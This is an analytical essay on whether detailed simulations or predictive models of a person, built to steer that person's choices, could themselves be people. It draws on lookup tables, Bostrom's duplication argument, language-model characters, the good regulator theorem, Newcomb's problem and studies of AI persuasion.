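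Another commenter considers cases that mix replaying with calculating. Instead of one table for Smith's whole brain, there could be one for each brain region, group of neurons, or single neuron. The smallest tables would cover only the simplest logical operations, such as AND and NOT, which are all an ordinary computer needs. The commenter suspects that using one huge table adds no experience, but that looking up each neuron's response probably does. In a mailing list post, *Re: Mathematical Model of GLUTs and Lookups*, Lee Corbin (2008) describes a machine that uses the current state of a whole system as the address of its next state, and so computes nothing. He thinks it would not be conscious even if it looked like ordinary computation from outside, a view that required him to give up strict functionalism.

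Homomorphic encryption can also hide a calculation while it is happening, because the computer works on encrypted data without ever decrypting it. A commenter who was confident that replays are harmless admitted to being uncertain about this case. A functionalist should be worried too, because the computer still has to work out each new state from the one before.

The same problem affects a trick in another forum post, *Morality of Doing Simulations Is Not Coherent*. A controller wants to know what someone would be like after an hour of torture, and needs only a single number from the result. He adds the data describing the person, S, to data describing some rocks, R, and runs the combined data forward. If F is the operation that moves a state forward in time, the post assumes that

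F(S + R) = F(S) + F(R).

The controller can then subtract the rocks' later state and read off his number. The post's writer argued that nobody had simulated the person, since S + R describes nothing that could exist. But the equation holds at every step, so subtracting the rocks' state at any step gives the person's exact state at that step. As commenters pointed out, the controller has simulated the person and some rocks at the same time. The writer withdrew the argument and concluded that consciousness comes in degrees.

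### Skipped moments

The physicist Anthony Aguirre's short story *A Simulacrum of Revenge* describes a simulation that skips most of the time between the moments it calculates. In the story, a djinn wants a human to suffer over and over. It simulates the human and their surroundings using quantum mechanics, calculating each moment from the last. This is exhausting, so the djinn looks for a shortcut.

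The djinn rewrites the human's quantum state as a sum of states with definite energies. In standard notation, the state at time *t* is

ψ(*t*) = Σ cₙ e^(−iEₙt/ħ) φₙ,

where each φₙ is a state with energy Eₙ, and cₙ is a complex number that gives its share of the starting state. As time passes, each term only rotates at its own steady rate. Finding the energy states takes an immense calculation, but after that the djinn can put in any time it likes and get the human's state at that time, without calculating anything in between.

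Now the djinn doesn't know where the suffering is. If it calculates a tenth of the moments, does the human suffer a tenth as much? If it calculates one moment, in which the human remembers being in pain, was there any pain? Perhaps the suffering happened during the immense calculation, but the calculation only rewrote the same state in a different form. If the suffering was there before the calculation, choosing the starting state and the laws would be enough to create it, and the djinn could create great happiness by imagining a slightly different formula.

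A functionalist has a fairly good reply to the djinn. In the original simulation, the human's state at one moment produced the state at the next. With the shortcut, the djinn calculates both states from the starting data and neither produces the other, so the later calculations may contain no experience. But the immense calculation might still have gone through something like the human's thoughts. A critic can also ask why a change of mathematical method should matter so much when the answers are identical.

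Skipping time is less puzzling when the simulation runs normally between skips. The forum essay *Mental Models Of People Can Be People* describes a simulated human whom a computer sometimes moves forward in time, adding the belief that time has passed. This would presumably still be a person, much as a patient is still a person after an anaesthetic. So the fundraiser could not avoid creating a person by skipping the hours between when the woman opens the letter and when she writes the cheque, if he still ran the simulation while she read it.

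He would be better off with a formula that went straight from the letter to the size of the gift, because it would leave out all the moments in which she might be frightened. Statistical models already make predictions this way, but less accurately. The djinn's method makes them perfectly, but only after a calculation that no real controller could carry out.

### Probabilities over possible people

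The fundraiser may not know whether the woman is lonely, religious or in debt. He could track how likely each possibility is instead of simulating one definite woman. Yudkowsky doubted that this kind of abstraction would keep a model from being conscious, since its abstract parts still interact. Whether his doubt is justified depends on how the model handles its probabilities.

Suppose it contains a list of complete minds, with a probability next to each. To find the probability of each mind-state *y* at the next step, it calculates

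pₜ₊₁(*y*) = Σ P(*y* | *x*) pₜ(*x*),

where the sum runs over every state *x* that might come before *y*. To do this, it has to work out what each possible woman would do next. This is similar to the trick with the rocks, since the model runs many people side by side and adds up the results. If a full emulation of one of these women would be a person, it isn't clear why writing "0.001" next to her should make her any less of one.

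The model could instead merge the women into one set of probabilities. Twenty yes-or-no facts about her have 2²⁰, or about a million, possible combinations. If the facts are independent, the model needs only twenty numbers, such as a 70 per cent chance that she is lonely. No person's state consists of being 70 per cent likely to be lonely, and a model with twenty numbers is very unlikely to be a person. It can predict the average gift from women like her quite well, but it misses ways in which the facts combine. For example, debt might make her ignore appeals unless she is also religious.

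As he adds these combinations, the model gets more accurate and its parts affect one another in more complicated ways. Yudkowsky's doubt is strongest here. A functionalist who thinks that interactions between thoughts make a mind would have to ask whether the model's probabilities for fear, belief and intention now influence one another as a person's fears, beliefs and intentions do. A critic would answer that a probability of fear is only information about fear, however it interacts with other probabilities. Nobody has shown at what point, if any, such a model becomes a mind.

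Programs often estimate probabilities by sampling, which means drawing many definite cases at random and counting the results. If each case is a detailed simulation of a person, the controller is again creating definite people, even though his final answer is only an average.

### Repeated, partial and unreliable runs

If the fundraiser runs the emulation twice with the same letter and the same starting state, a computer that makes no errors will do the same thing both times. Bostrom and Shulman's view that two runs contain twice as much experience as one draws on an earlier paper, *Quantity of experience* (Bostrom 2006), in which Bostrom imagines two brains in identical states. He calls the view that there are two streams of experience "Duplication" and the view that there is only one "Unification".

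Bostrom argues for Duplication mainly by showing what follows if it is false. If Unification is true, copying a brain in severe pain adds no pain to the world. And if the universe is infinite, every possible state of a human brain probably exists somewhere already, so nobody could ever cause any pain. Your brain might also start producing experience at 10:32 tonight, when it enters a state no other brain has been in, and stop at 10:34. These examples make Unification hard to believe, but they may be less persuasive to someone who shares the view of the philosopher Arnold Zuboff (1990), who accepts Unification because he holds that all conscious life contains only one person.

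This affects how the fundraiser should organise his trials. Suppose all ten thousand letters share an opening that takes one minute to read. If he runs each letter from the start, the simulated woman reads the same opening ten thousand times. If he runs the opening once, saves her state and continues from there with each letter, he avoids 9,999 minutes of reading, or almost seven of the 69 days of experience. On Unification, this saves computing power but makes no moral difference, whereas on Duplication it also removes whatever she would have experienced in those minutes.

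Bostrom also asks when one mind becomes two. He imagines splitting every copper wire in a conscious computer lengthwise. Drawing an imaginary line down the wires changes nothing. Putting a thin layer of insulation along that line makes two separate computers, he argues, because a change in one half can no longer affect the other. Moving the halves apart afterwards makes no difference. But if each component is doubled and the two signals join again before the next component, there is still only one mind, since a single component is too simple to have experiences.

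The fundraiser might well run into this difference, because engineers sometimes do a calculation twice to catch errors. Bostrom's argument suggests that there is one simulated woman if his computer does each small operation twice and combines the results immediately, but two if it runs the whole emulation twice and compares the answers at the end. Running a large part of the emulation twice for long enough might duplicate only a fragment of her experience.

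Bostrom describes a computer built from logic gates that each give the right output with a probability of 0.99. It would usually fail to run a complicated program, but by luck it might go through exactly the right steps. The less reliable the gates are, the more a lucky run looks like a coincidence rather than a run of the program. Bostrom finds it implausible that experience would vanish at some exact level of reliability. He suggests that its *quantity* falls smoothly, so that a run might contain 0.85 of a mind. The experience would feel the same, but there would be less of it, just as there is less pain if one person has a headache than if two people do.

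This would not help a controller much. A program that needed only a thousand of these gates to work would run without an error about once in 23,000 attempts, and an emulation needs vastly more operations than that. Hardware unreliable enough to reduce the woman's experience in this way would also make her useless for prediction.

The idea matters more for Chalmers' argument about gradually replacing neurons. Chalmers thought that fading experience would leave the woman badly wrong about what she was seeing. But if only the quantity of her experience fell, a sunset would look just as colourful to her, and her reports would be correct, for as long as she had any experience. Bostrom says that this undercuts one argument that silicon copies are conscious, but doesn't show that they aren't. A sceptic would still need to explain why perfectly reliable silicon parts would reduce the quantity of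 experience.

### People we imagine

A fundraiser can try out a letter without a computer by picturing the woman opening it and guessing what she will do. *Mental Models Of People Can Be People* argues that such imagined people may sometimes be real moral patients. Its writer used to create fictional characters by keeping track of their emotions and beliefs, then letting their behaviour come to mind. These characters had little sensory detail, and the writer skipped the time between scenes. The writer could find nothing missing that would rule them out as people, since people who are blind or deaf are still people, and so, presumably, is a simulated human who sometimes jumps forward in time. The writer concluded that discarding a detailed character forever is a kind of killing, and recommends that people stop creating such characters.

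The best reply in the comments is that the imaginer does all the feeling. When the commenter imagines a character, they use their own capacity to see, feel and think, and can't use it for anything else at the same time. They compare themselves to a robot that stores ten other personalities in its backpack but has only enough processing power to run one mind at a time, so only one being can have a good or bad day. The commenter adds that a truly separate person in their head should sometimes mishear them, get distracted or refuse to talk, and should have changed after being left alone for a week, but their own characters do none of this.

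The essay's writer objects that this argument proves too much. If a conscious AI simulated you inside its own mind, you would still be a person. Someone with a hugely improved memory might calculate every step of a simulated human in their head without feeling what the human felt. These are fair points against the claim that no mind can contain another. But they do little to show that ordinary imagination contains another mind, because both examples involve calculating a human in detail, while a novelist only guesses. The writer can't name a feature that imagined characters lack, but this is weak evidence that they are people when nobody knows which features matter.

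In practice, the fundraiser can predict the woman only roughly by imagining her, because he leaves out nearly all of her brain and fills the gaps with his own reactions. If he winces while picturing her reading a cruel letter, the distress is his own. He can't explain away any distress in his emulation by saying it belongs to the computer running it, because the computer has no feelings of its own.

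### Characters played by language models

A language model, a program trained on a great deal of text to predict what comes next, can also play the woman. The fundraiser gives it her letters and asks it to answer as she would. Its replies may then be written in the first person, as a widow in Leeds who is worried about her heating bill. How well such imitations predict real individuals is a separate empirical question. The moral puzzle is whom he might harm, since there are at least two candidates: the character and the model that plays her.

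Yudkowsky's point about lookup tables helps explain what the character says. In *GAZP vs. GLUT*, he considered a chatbot that remixes what amateurs have written about consciousness. Such a program might say all the right things without being conscious, because conscious people wrote the text it remixes. This also removes part of the worry about how the table was filled in. The woman and millions of others wrote the text in the course of their lives, so nobody had to run and delete copies of her to produce it.

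*A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025) goes further and argues that these models are not conscious at all. It starts from a dilemma similar to the unfolding argument. A theory that bases consciousness only on inputs and outputs is trivial, while a theory based on internal workings can imply that only one of two systems is conscious even though they behave identically. The paper argues that this dilemma is especially damaging for language models because they are much closer than brains to substitutes such as lookup tables, which are not conscious under any serious theory. It proposes that humans escape the dilemma through continual learning, since human brains keep changing as they learn, while the trained network in a deployed language model stays fixed.

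If this is right, neither the character nor the model playing her is conscious, so neither is a moral patient on that basis. But a language model can be closer to a lookup table than a brain is without being one, and the text of a conversation already gives it a changing record to work from. The proposed line is also awkward for emulations. If someone froze the connections between the simulated woman's neurons for ten minutes, she could form few lasting memories, but it is not obvious that she would stop being afraid. The paper acknowledges that continual learning in future AI could change its conclusion.

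In *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2024), Ward proposes agency, self-awareness and an understanding of other minds as necessary conditions for personhood, rather than for consciousness, and concludes that no AI system of the time could plausibly count as a person. It matters whether we apply these conditions to the character or the model. The character seems to know that she is a widow, but nothing in the computer is actually a widow. If the model were self-aware, it would presumably know that it was playing a part.

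A character's distress is a poor guide to whether anyone is suffering. An actor playing a terrified woman may be bored. Similarly, if a language model had feelings, it might not be frightened when the character it was playing said she was, or content when she sounded cheerful. A functionalist might still count the character as a being in her own right if the model reproduced how her fears and beliefs affect one another, and not just the sentences they lead to, but a critic would say that the model only writes about her.

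*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) treats personhood as a status that a community gives to those who take part in it and follow its norms, rather than as something to be found in their inner properties. Giving this status is one way of working out how to live together. On this view, a character that lasts for ten minutes on a fundraiser's computer is not a person, because no community has recognised her. A full emulation that he kept secret would not be a person either, however much it suffered. The view may be useful for deciding which AI systems should be able to sign contracts, but the fundraiser can't use it to find out whether he is hurting anyone.

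He can't find out whether the simulation is a person by checking his predictions either. A lookup table could match the woman's emulation word for word, and on most views it wouldn't be a person. Leaving things out isn't enough to prevent the emulation from being a person. It could lose its sight, its childhood memories and every second hour of its life, and still be a person who was afraid of his letter.

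## How much of a person must be modelled to steer them

The minimum accuracy the fundraiser needs, *a*, depends on the response he wants from the woman and the letters he can send. He can ignore anything in her head that doesn't affect how well any of the letters work, such as a tune she keeps humming. A little probability theory makes this precise.

### What the controller can ignore

Let *s* be the woman's complete inner state when she opens the envelope, *m* a letter on the fundraiser's menu, and *r* her response. P(*r* | *m*, *s*) is the probability of that response to that letter in that state. Two states, *s* and *s*′, are equivalent for his purposes if

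P(*r* | *m*, *s*) = P(*r* | *m*, *s*′)

for every letter on the menu and every response.

He can put all equivalent states in one group. If he values each response at *u*(*r*), the expected value of sending a letter is

Σ *u*(*r*) P(*r* | *m*, *s*),

where the sum runs over the possible responses. This is the same for every state in a group, so once he knows which group she is in, knowing more about her would not help him choose. If he made the groups any larger, he would be treating two states alike when some letter affects them differently.

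Statisticians have a similar idea, called a *sufficient statistic*. If someone estimates a coin's bias from 100 independent tosses, the number of heads is sufficient because the order of heads and tails provides no further evidence about the bias. It is also *minimal* because anyone can calculate it from any other sufficient statistic, such as the full record of tosses. Similarly, the woman's group is a minimal sufficient summary of her state for predicting how she will respond to these letters.

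Adding letters to the menu can split groups but never merge them. Two states might lead her to respond differently to an appeal for a dogs' home but identically to every other letter. If the menu contained everything anyone could write, and the responses included everything she could say or do, the division into groups would be very fine. Even then, it would only record how she would behave, and a lookup table can do that without working like a brain.

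If the fundraiser only wants to know which letter is best, he can merge all the states that have the same best letter, even if their probabilities differ. With ten thousand letters he needs at most ten thousand groups, and he can label each with 14 binary digits, since 2¹⁴ is 16,384. Nobody would call such a label a person. The difficulty is finding out which label is hers, and the definition doesn't include a method for that. He might infer it from her past donations or ask her some questions, but he might also be tempted to run the emulation.

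He needs finer groups if he plans to write every month. Two states then belong together only if each letter also gives them the same chances of moving into every other group. A woman who is about to lose patience might respond to January's letter the same way as one who isn't, but he would have to put them in separate groups because they may respond differently to February's.

### What a good regulator must contain

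A well-known theorem about control seems to require much more detail. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) say that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be "isomorphic with the system being regulated", meaning that the two structures match one to one. If the system is a woman, this seems to mean that the best controller has to contain a copy of her.

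Later accounts give a weaker version. According to *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026), the simplest optimal regulator must be a *homomorphic* image of the system, which means that many states of the system can map to one state of the model. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues explain in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (2025) that a model in Conant and Ashby's sense behaves roughly like a coarse-grained version of the thing it models. A rule that gives the fundraiser one letter for each group of the woman's states could be such a model, and might have only a handful of states.

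The theorem also applies only to good regulators that are not "unnecessarily complex", as Virgo and colleagues point out, so it doesn't cover a controller who runs an emulation when a short questionnaire would work as well. Its original form assumes that the regulator knows the system's state perfectly, which no fundraiser does. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) describes the theorem's premises as highly unlikely to hold in real-world settings.

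Conant and Ashby's measure of success is also odd for someone who wants a particular answer. They count a regulator as successful when it makes the entropy of the outcome, −Σ *p* log *p*, as small as possible. Entropy measures uncertainty and is zero when the outcome is certain, so a fundraiser whose letters never worked would score as well as one whose letters always did.

Virgo and colleagues replace this with a set of "good" states, such as a room temperature between 19 and 25 °C. An agent is a good regulator if the agent and its environment can start in some range of good states and never leave it. They prove that an observer can always interpret such an agent as having beliefs about its environment and updating them consistently. But these beliefs may be trivial. If a fundraiser sent everyone the same letter and everyone gave, an observer could describe him as believing only that people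 give when he asks.

The good regulator theorem is no reason to think that an effective controller must contain a person. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) gives the example of a thermostat, which contains a model of the room's temperature in the relevant sense, though nobody concludes that it is conscious. Even if every good regulator has a model, the theorem doesn't settle which kinds of model would have experiences.

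### Models built for planning

AI researchers reached a similar conclusion while trying to save memory and computation. In reinforcement learning, a program learns to act in ways that bring it reward, and it may plan ahead using a model of its environment. A policy, π, is a rule for choosing actions. A value function, *v*, estimates how much reward will eventually follow from each state. The program can improve this estimate with a Bellman update:

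(T_π *v*)(*s*) = E[*R* + γ*v*(*s*′)]

Here *R* is the immediate reward, *s*′ is the next state, and γ is a number that makes later rewards count for less. E means the average over what might happen if the program follows the policy.

Grimm (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, calls two models value equivalent, for a given set of policies and functions, if they produce the same Bellman updates. A model can therefore be wrong about the weather, for example, if the weather doesn't affect these updates. Grimm argues that the principle can lead to simpler models that perform just as well, and that it explains some of the success of programs such as MuZero, which learned to play chess and Go without being told the rules. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) adds that older methods learn a model without regard to its intended use, and so may model irrelevant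 details.

Yudkowsky's worry is less pressing for controllers that build value-equivalent models. He imagined a machine looking for the most accurate model of a human. A machine looking for a value-equivalent model has an incentive to leave out detail that would not affect its plans, because that detail would require more computation and bring no benefit.

However, this pressure doesn't specifically exclude the parts of a mind that matter most morally. If the fundraiser's letters work by frightening the woman, her fear affects his rewards, so his model has to represent it somehow. A single number for how frightened she is might be enough. But each policy he wants to compare adds another condition the model must satisfy, and if a controller wants to compare every policy available to him, very few models much simpler than the woman may satisfy them all.

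### An example with three messages

The numbers in the following example are only an illustration. A controller has three messages and wants a yes. Half of his targets are of type X and half are of type Y, with these chances of saying yes:

| Targets | Message 1 | Message 2 | Message 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type X | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Type Y | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.40 |

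If he knows only the averages, he sends everyone message 2 and gets a yes 45 per cent of the time. If he knows each target's type, he sends message 2 to type X and message 3 to type Y, and gets a yes 60 per cent of the time. His model of a target then has only two possible states. If message 1 were the only one available, the model would need only one state, since both types respond to that message alike.

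He doesn't have to be certain of the type. If he guesses it correctly with probability *q*, whichever type the target is, his chance of a yes is

0.60*q* + 0.25(1 − *q*),

because the message meant for the other type works a quarter of the time on average. With 80 per cent accuracy he gets a yes 53 per cent of the time. Below about 57 per cent accuracy, he would do better to ignore his guesses and send everyone message 2.

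Now suppose he can simulate each target perfectly at the moment the message arrives, including whatever passing thoughts might make the same person say yes today and no tomorrow. He can find any message that would work, so he fails only if all three would fail. If the outcomes are independent across messages for each type, his chance of a yes is

1 − (0.70 × 0.40 × 0.80) = 0.776 for type X

1 − (0.70 × 0.70 × 0.40) = 0.804 for type Y,

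or 0.79 on average. Compared with using only the averages, knowing the types gains him 15 percentage points and the simulation gains him another 19. A model with two states gives him a good part of the benefit, but he still has a reason to want the simulation.

The benefit of simulation depends heavily on the assumption of independence. Suppose instead that each target's generosity varies from day to day, and that he says yes to any message persuasive enough for his generosity that day. Whenever a weaker message would work, the strongest would work too, so the simulation would not improve on 0.60. At the other extreme, different moods might favour different messages so that one of the three always works, and the simulation would succeed every time. To tell how much a simulation would help, a controller needs to know both the success rate of each message and how often one message would work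 on someone when another would fail.

Each message he tests takes another run, which creates another person if a simulation this good is a person. He can make fewer runs by starting with the message that suits the target's type. If it fails, he tests message 1, and if that fails too, he may as well send the remaining message untested. He averages 1.4 runs per target this way. For a thousand targets, he makes about 1,400 runs and gets 190 more yeses than he would by knowing only their types. That is more than seven simulated people for each additional yes. The fundraiser's ten thousand runs for one cheque are an extreme case.

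He could try to get the same result by sending real people a second message whenever the first failed, but they would remember the first and might be annoyed by it. He can reset a simulation, which makes it both useful to him and morally dangerous.

### Newcomb's problem

The three-message example assumes that the controller can learn someone's type. The question of whether he could predict real people well enough without simulating them comes up in Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about rational choice that the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969.

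In the puzzle, you may take either an opaque box alone or both the opaque box and a transparent box containing $1,000. A predictor has already forecast your choice, and you believe it is likely to be right. It put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted that you would take both.

Evidential decision theorists judge an action by what you should expect if you learn that you have done it. Let *R* be the probability that the predictor is right, whichever choice you make. The expected winnings are

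1,000,000*R* for taking one box

1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − *R*) for taking both.

Taking one box has the higher expected winnings when 2,000,000*R* is greater than 1,001,000, or when *R* is greater than 0.5005. The evidential argument therefore favours one box even if the predictor is only slightly more accurate than a coin toss. At an accuracy of 0.9, the expected winnings are $900,000 for one box and $101,000 for both. Causal decision theorists judge an action by what it causes. Since your choice can't change what is already in the opaque box, they recommend taking both, however accurate the predictor is.

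In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026), the statistician Radford Neal argues that a predictor in Newcomb's problem could achieve modest accuracy without exotic technology. The predictor could sort people into categories, using facts such as where they were born and whether they have studied philosophy, and find out how often people in each category take one box.

Neal invents an example in which people fall into two categories. In the larger, which contains 80 per cent of people, only 5 per cent take one box. In the smaller, 55 per cent do. A predictor that always predicts the majority choice in each category is right about 73 per cent of one-boxers and 89 per cent of two-boxers. Neal wants it to be equally accurate about one-boxers and two-boxers, since otherwise it could be right about 85 per cent of people by always predicting two boxes. It can reach 77 per cent accuracy for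 each group if it sometimes predicts one box at random for people in the larger category.

More facts would help, but twenty yes-or-no facts would give about a million categories, far too many to study one by one. Neal suggests a statistical model that relates the facts and the choice only in pairs, which needs 231 numbers rather than about two million. It would miss any effect that involves three things at once. The predictor could then sort people into bands by their estimated chance of taking one box and measure how each band behaves. This resembles grouping states by their response probabilities, except that the predictor only estimates those probabilities from outside.

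Neal's predictor could make these measurements without creating anyone, but it would have to lie to many existing people. People's answers to a hypothetical question may differ from what they would do with real money, so the predictor has to convince test subjects that it is already accurate. If their behaviour doesn't match the accuracy it claimed, it must try another figure on a new group, until it finds one that is still true when people believe it.

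All this shows that categories could give useful accuracy, not that anyone has achieved it. In Neal's example of a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, a predictor might use church membership lists or library records, but Neal assumes its accuracy of 0.8 rather than deriving it. He also discusses an experiment in which Shafir and Tversky (1992) told 40 people that a program had predicted their choices, though no such program existed. Shafir and Tversky later found a simple rule, based on the subjects' earlier answers, that would have correctly predicted the choices of 70 per cent of one-boxers and 71 per cent of two-boxers. Neal thinks these figures are probably too high, because they chose the rule using the same 40 people they tested it on. Still, much lower accuracy would be enough for a controller with an ordinary commercial aim.

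### Whether near-perfect prediction needs a simulation

Neal thinks the predictor would have to simulate people's thoughts in detail, along with their surroundings, to reach an accuracy of about 0.9999. Some people change their minds several times while they deliberate, and their final choice might depend on whether they happen to recall a particular memory or whether their pencil breaks in the middle of a calculation. Neal assumes a functionalist view, on which the simulated person would be conscious and couldn't tell whether they were the original. If so, *a* would be above *p* for any controller who needed this much accuracy.

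Simple arithmetic supports Neal. Suppose one person in a thousand makes a choice that depends on an accident of this kind, and the accident is equally likely to push the choice either way. A predictor that ignores these accidents will be wrong about half of these people, so its accuracy cannot exceed 0.9995. To reach 0.9999, it would have to foresee most of the accidents, and it cannot predict from a person's category when their pencil will break.

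This applies only to choices on which thoughtful people disagree. Anyone can predict with near certainty, without simulation, that the woman will not eat the fundraiser's letter. A controller can also make people easier to predict. He can provide a pen so that a broken pencil doesn't affect the outcome, and ask for an answer on the doorstep so that a stray memory has less time to surface. Neal's predictor has to give people ample time to think, because otherwise the puzzle would lose its interest, but a fundraiser does not.

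Simulation might not even achieve this accuracy. Neal's predictor would have to measure the person's brain and body in detail, record the contents of the room where they will deliberate, and isolate the room from the outside world. It would then have to run the simulation faster than real life. Neal considers slowing the real person down with a strong gravitational field instead, though he calls such methods "utterly impractical". Present technology is very far from any of this. The no-cloning theorem of quantum mechanics also rules out an exact copy, though the measurements could in principle be arbitrarily precise if the world obeyed classical physics.

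A less exact copy would be enough if thought depends only on coarser features of the brain, but nobody knows whether it does. Neal guesses that it's possible in principle to create a conscious being quite similar to the participant, but that some of these beings would have a significant chance of choosing differently. If he is right, a controller could make a copy accurate enough to be a person but not accurate enough to predict the participant reliably.

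Artificial participants would be easier to predict. If an AI ran on an ordinary digital computer and its environment was also digital, someone could predict its choice by copying both and running them on a faster machine. Neal thinks the prediction would be perfect, but this method would run the whole participant again, so it wouldn't avoid simulation.

### Computational irreducibility

Some computer scientists and physicists have a more general reason for thinking that simulation is unavoidable. Stephen Wolfram calls a system *computationally irreducible* if the only way to find out what it will do is to work through every step. He strongly suspects that human behaviour is irreducible, but he does not prove it. Planetary orbits, by contrast, can be predicted with a shortcut. Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, note that Kepler's laws approximate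 the orbit of a gas planet well without mentioning its molecules. This is the kind of scale separation that researchers hope to find in the brain.

The physicist Seth Lloyd proved that any general method for predicting whether a decision-maker will decide within a certain time, and what it will decide, must sometimes take longer than that time. If the method were always faster, someone could build a decision-maker that ran the method on itself and then did the opposite of what it predicted, making the prediction wrong. But this only shows that no method is fast for *every* decision-maker. The woman is not running the fundraiser's method in order to defy it, so he may have a shortcut for predicting her decision.

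The simulated woman's moral standing does not depend on how long the prediction takes. Krumm and Müller are more relevant here, because they ask what a successful prediction has to contain. They imagine a cook called John who sometimes makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup because he remembers his late Canadian wife. Someone scans his apartment and has a computer work out what he will make for breakfast. Must the computer, in some sense, also think about John's wife? Krumm and Müller conjecture that it typically must, even if the computer takes much longer than John does. If so, universal computers, which can reproduce the output of any program, usually do this by going through something like the program's own steps.

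If the conjecture is true of people, Yudkowsky's worry becomes much harder to escape, because every successful prediction of John's breakfast would contain his thoughts and emotions, or at least something that corresponds to them. Krumm and Müller could not settle the conjecture and had trouble even stating it precisely. They describe a machine that simulates a program while encrypting nearly everything except the part it is working on. The machine seems to go through the program's states, but no simple procedure could read them off it. If complicated procedures are allowed, however, a machine that only counts could qualify as a simulation of anything, because the procedure could compute the program's states itself. Krumm and Müller suggest requiring the procedure to preserve structure, so that similar states of the program correspond to similar states of the machine, but they have no exact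 definition of similarity.

Even a proof of the conjecture might not apply to the fundraiser. The conjecture concerns machines that can exactly reproduce the output of every program, and it allows for exceptions. The fundraiser wants to predict one woman's response to ten thousand letters, and he would accept predictions that are probably right. A program built only for this could use a method that would be useless for anything else.

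### Prediction by proof

It is sometimes possible to predict a program's output without running it. For example, the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2 gives the result of a program that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to *n* one at a time. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) gives a more surprising example. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the paper, the players are programs that can read each other's code. One program, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects.

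If two FairBots tried to predict each other by simulation, each would have to simulate the other simulating it, and neither would ever finish. With proofs, they cooperate:

1. Suppose there is a proof that both cooperate. Each FairBot will find it and cooperate, so both do cooperate.
2. This reasoning can itself be turned into a proof. So it is provable that *if* there is a proof that both cooperate, then both cooperate.
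3. According to Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, whenever a formal system can prove "if there is a proof of C, then C", it can also prove C.
4. So there is a proof that both cooperate. Each FairBot finds it, and both cooperate.

Each program correctly predicts the other without running it, even though their choices depend on each other, which might be expected to make prediction especially difficult. Accurate prediction therefore does not always require step-by-step simulation.

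Humans are unlike FairBot, which is a few lines of code that someone wrote to follow a clear rule. The woman has no code for the fundraiser to read. Her emulation does, but most of what determines her choices would be in the data from her scan, and there is no reason to expect a short proof of what she will do with a letter. The shortest proof might go through the emulation's states one by one. Finding it would mean working out each state from the one before, and a functionalist would question whether that differs from running her.

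A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay suggested forbidding a machine to run detailed models of people while still letting it think about their abstract mathematical properties. The commenter added that this thinking would need checking too, in case it turned into a simulation. That check seems necessary, because reasoning about a person is safer than simulating one only if the reasoning leaves most of the person out, and nobody has shown how to do that for a human choice that is hard to predict.

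### Fixing a whole life in advance

Another commenter on the same essay turned the problem into an argument about free will. An incompatibilist, who thinks free will is impossible if earlier causes determine everything, says that a godlike being could fix your entire life by choosing the laws of physics and the initial conditions of the universe, leaving you with no free will. A compatibilist, who thinks free will and determinism can both exist, replies that the being would have to model people so well that the models would be people themselves, so there would still be people whose lives nobody had designed. Designing their lives too would require further models, which would also be people.

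The commenter's incompatibilist answers first that there might be models of human behaviour that are not people. The second answer is that even if there aren't, people still do not create themselves, because their heredity and environment fix their lives whether or not anyone planned those lives. The second answer seems decisive on free will. If the woman lacks free will because of what happened before she was born, she still lacks it if someone else once lived through a copy of her life.

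The philosopher Z. Huey Wen draws a different lesson from similar cases in *Simulation & Manipulation* (2025), which compares simulations with Alfred Mele's example of a powerful being who designs a person's beginnings so that they will later make a particular choice. In both cases, one party sets up an earlier state, and laws that neither party controls lead to a later state that the other party brings about with apparent autonomy. Wen argues that people are morally responsible in both cases or in neither, and probably in both.

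Wen mentions one difference, though he doesn't think it affects responsibility. A manipulator is typically confident of getting the intended result, while people who run simulations are often unsure what will happen. This difference matters for mind crime because someone who merely chooses a universe's initial conditions and lets it run doesn't have to model anybody. The compatibilist's argument works only against a being that wants a *particular* life and has to find out which initial conditions would lead to it. If human lives are computationally irreducible, that being can find out only by running them.

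A whole life also requires much more accuracy than a letter. Suppose the being has a 99.99 per cent chance of predicting each of 10,000 important choices correctly, and its errors are independent. It then has only a 37 per cent chance of getting them all right. One mistake may also put the person in situations the being never considered, so its later predictions may no longer apply.

An ordinary controller can avoid most of this by watching what happens and adjusting. A thermostat turns on the heating when the room gets colder, so it doesn't have to predict when someone will open a window. If the fundraiser's first letter fails, he can use the woman's reply to write a different letter, at the risk of annoying her. The more often he can do this, the less he has to know about her in advance.

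## How much detail persuasion has needed in practice

An experiment can put an upper limit on *a*, the least accuracy that a model needs to be useful. If a persuader changes listeners' minds while knowing almost nothing about them, that kind of persuasion doesn't require a detailed model of the listener. Language models make such experiments much easier, because one program can talk to thousands of people and researchers can control the information it gets about each of them.

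### What a profile adds

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 19 language models argued about politics with 76,977 adults in the UK. Each participant rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked to a model that tried to persuade them of a set position, then rated the statement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

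Some of the models also received a profile of the person, with their starting score, their explanation of it and, in some versions, nine further facts such as their age, gender and party. The researchers put the profile in the model's instructions, trained the model on conversations that came with profiles, or trained a second model to pick the reply most likely to persuade someone with that profile. Across these methods, the profile added an average of 0.43 points to the shift in opinion (95 per cent confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than one point in any of the experiments. By comparison, telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence added 2.29 points over telling it only to be persuasive.

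These figures measure what a profile adds to a conversation, which already reveals a good deal about the person. A model without a profile can still read the woman's objection and answer it, so the small gain doesn't mean a persuader could ignore her completely. The same experiments found that conversations were 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a single 200-word message. This could be because the conversations contained more arguments, because the model could respond, or both.

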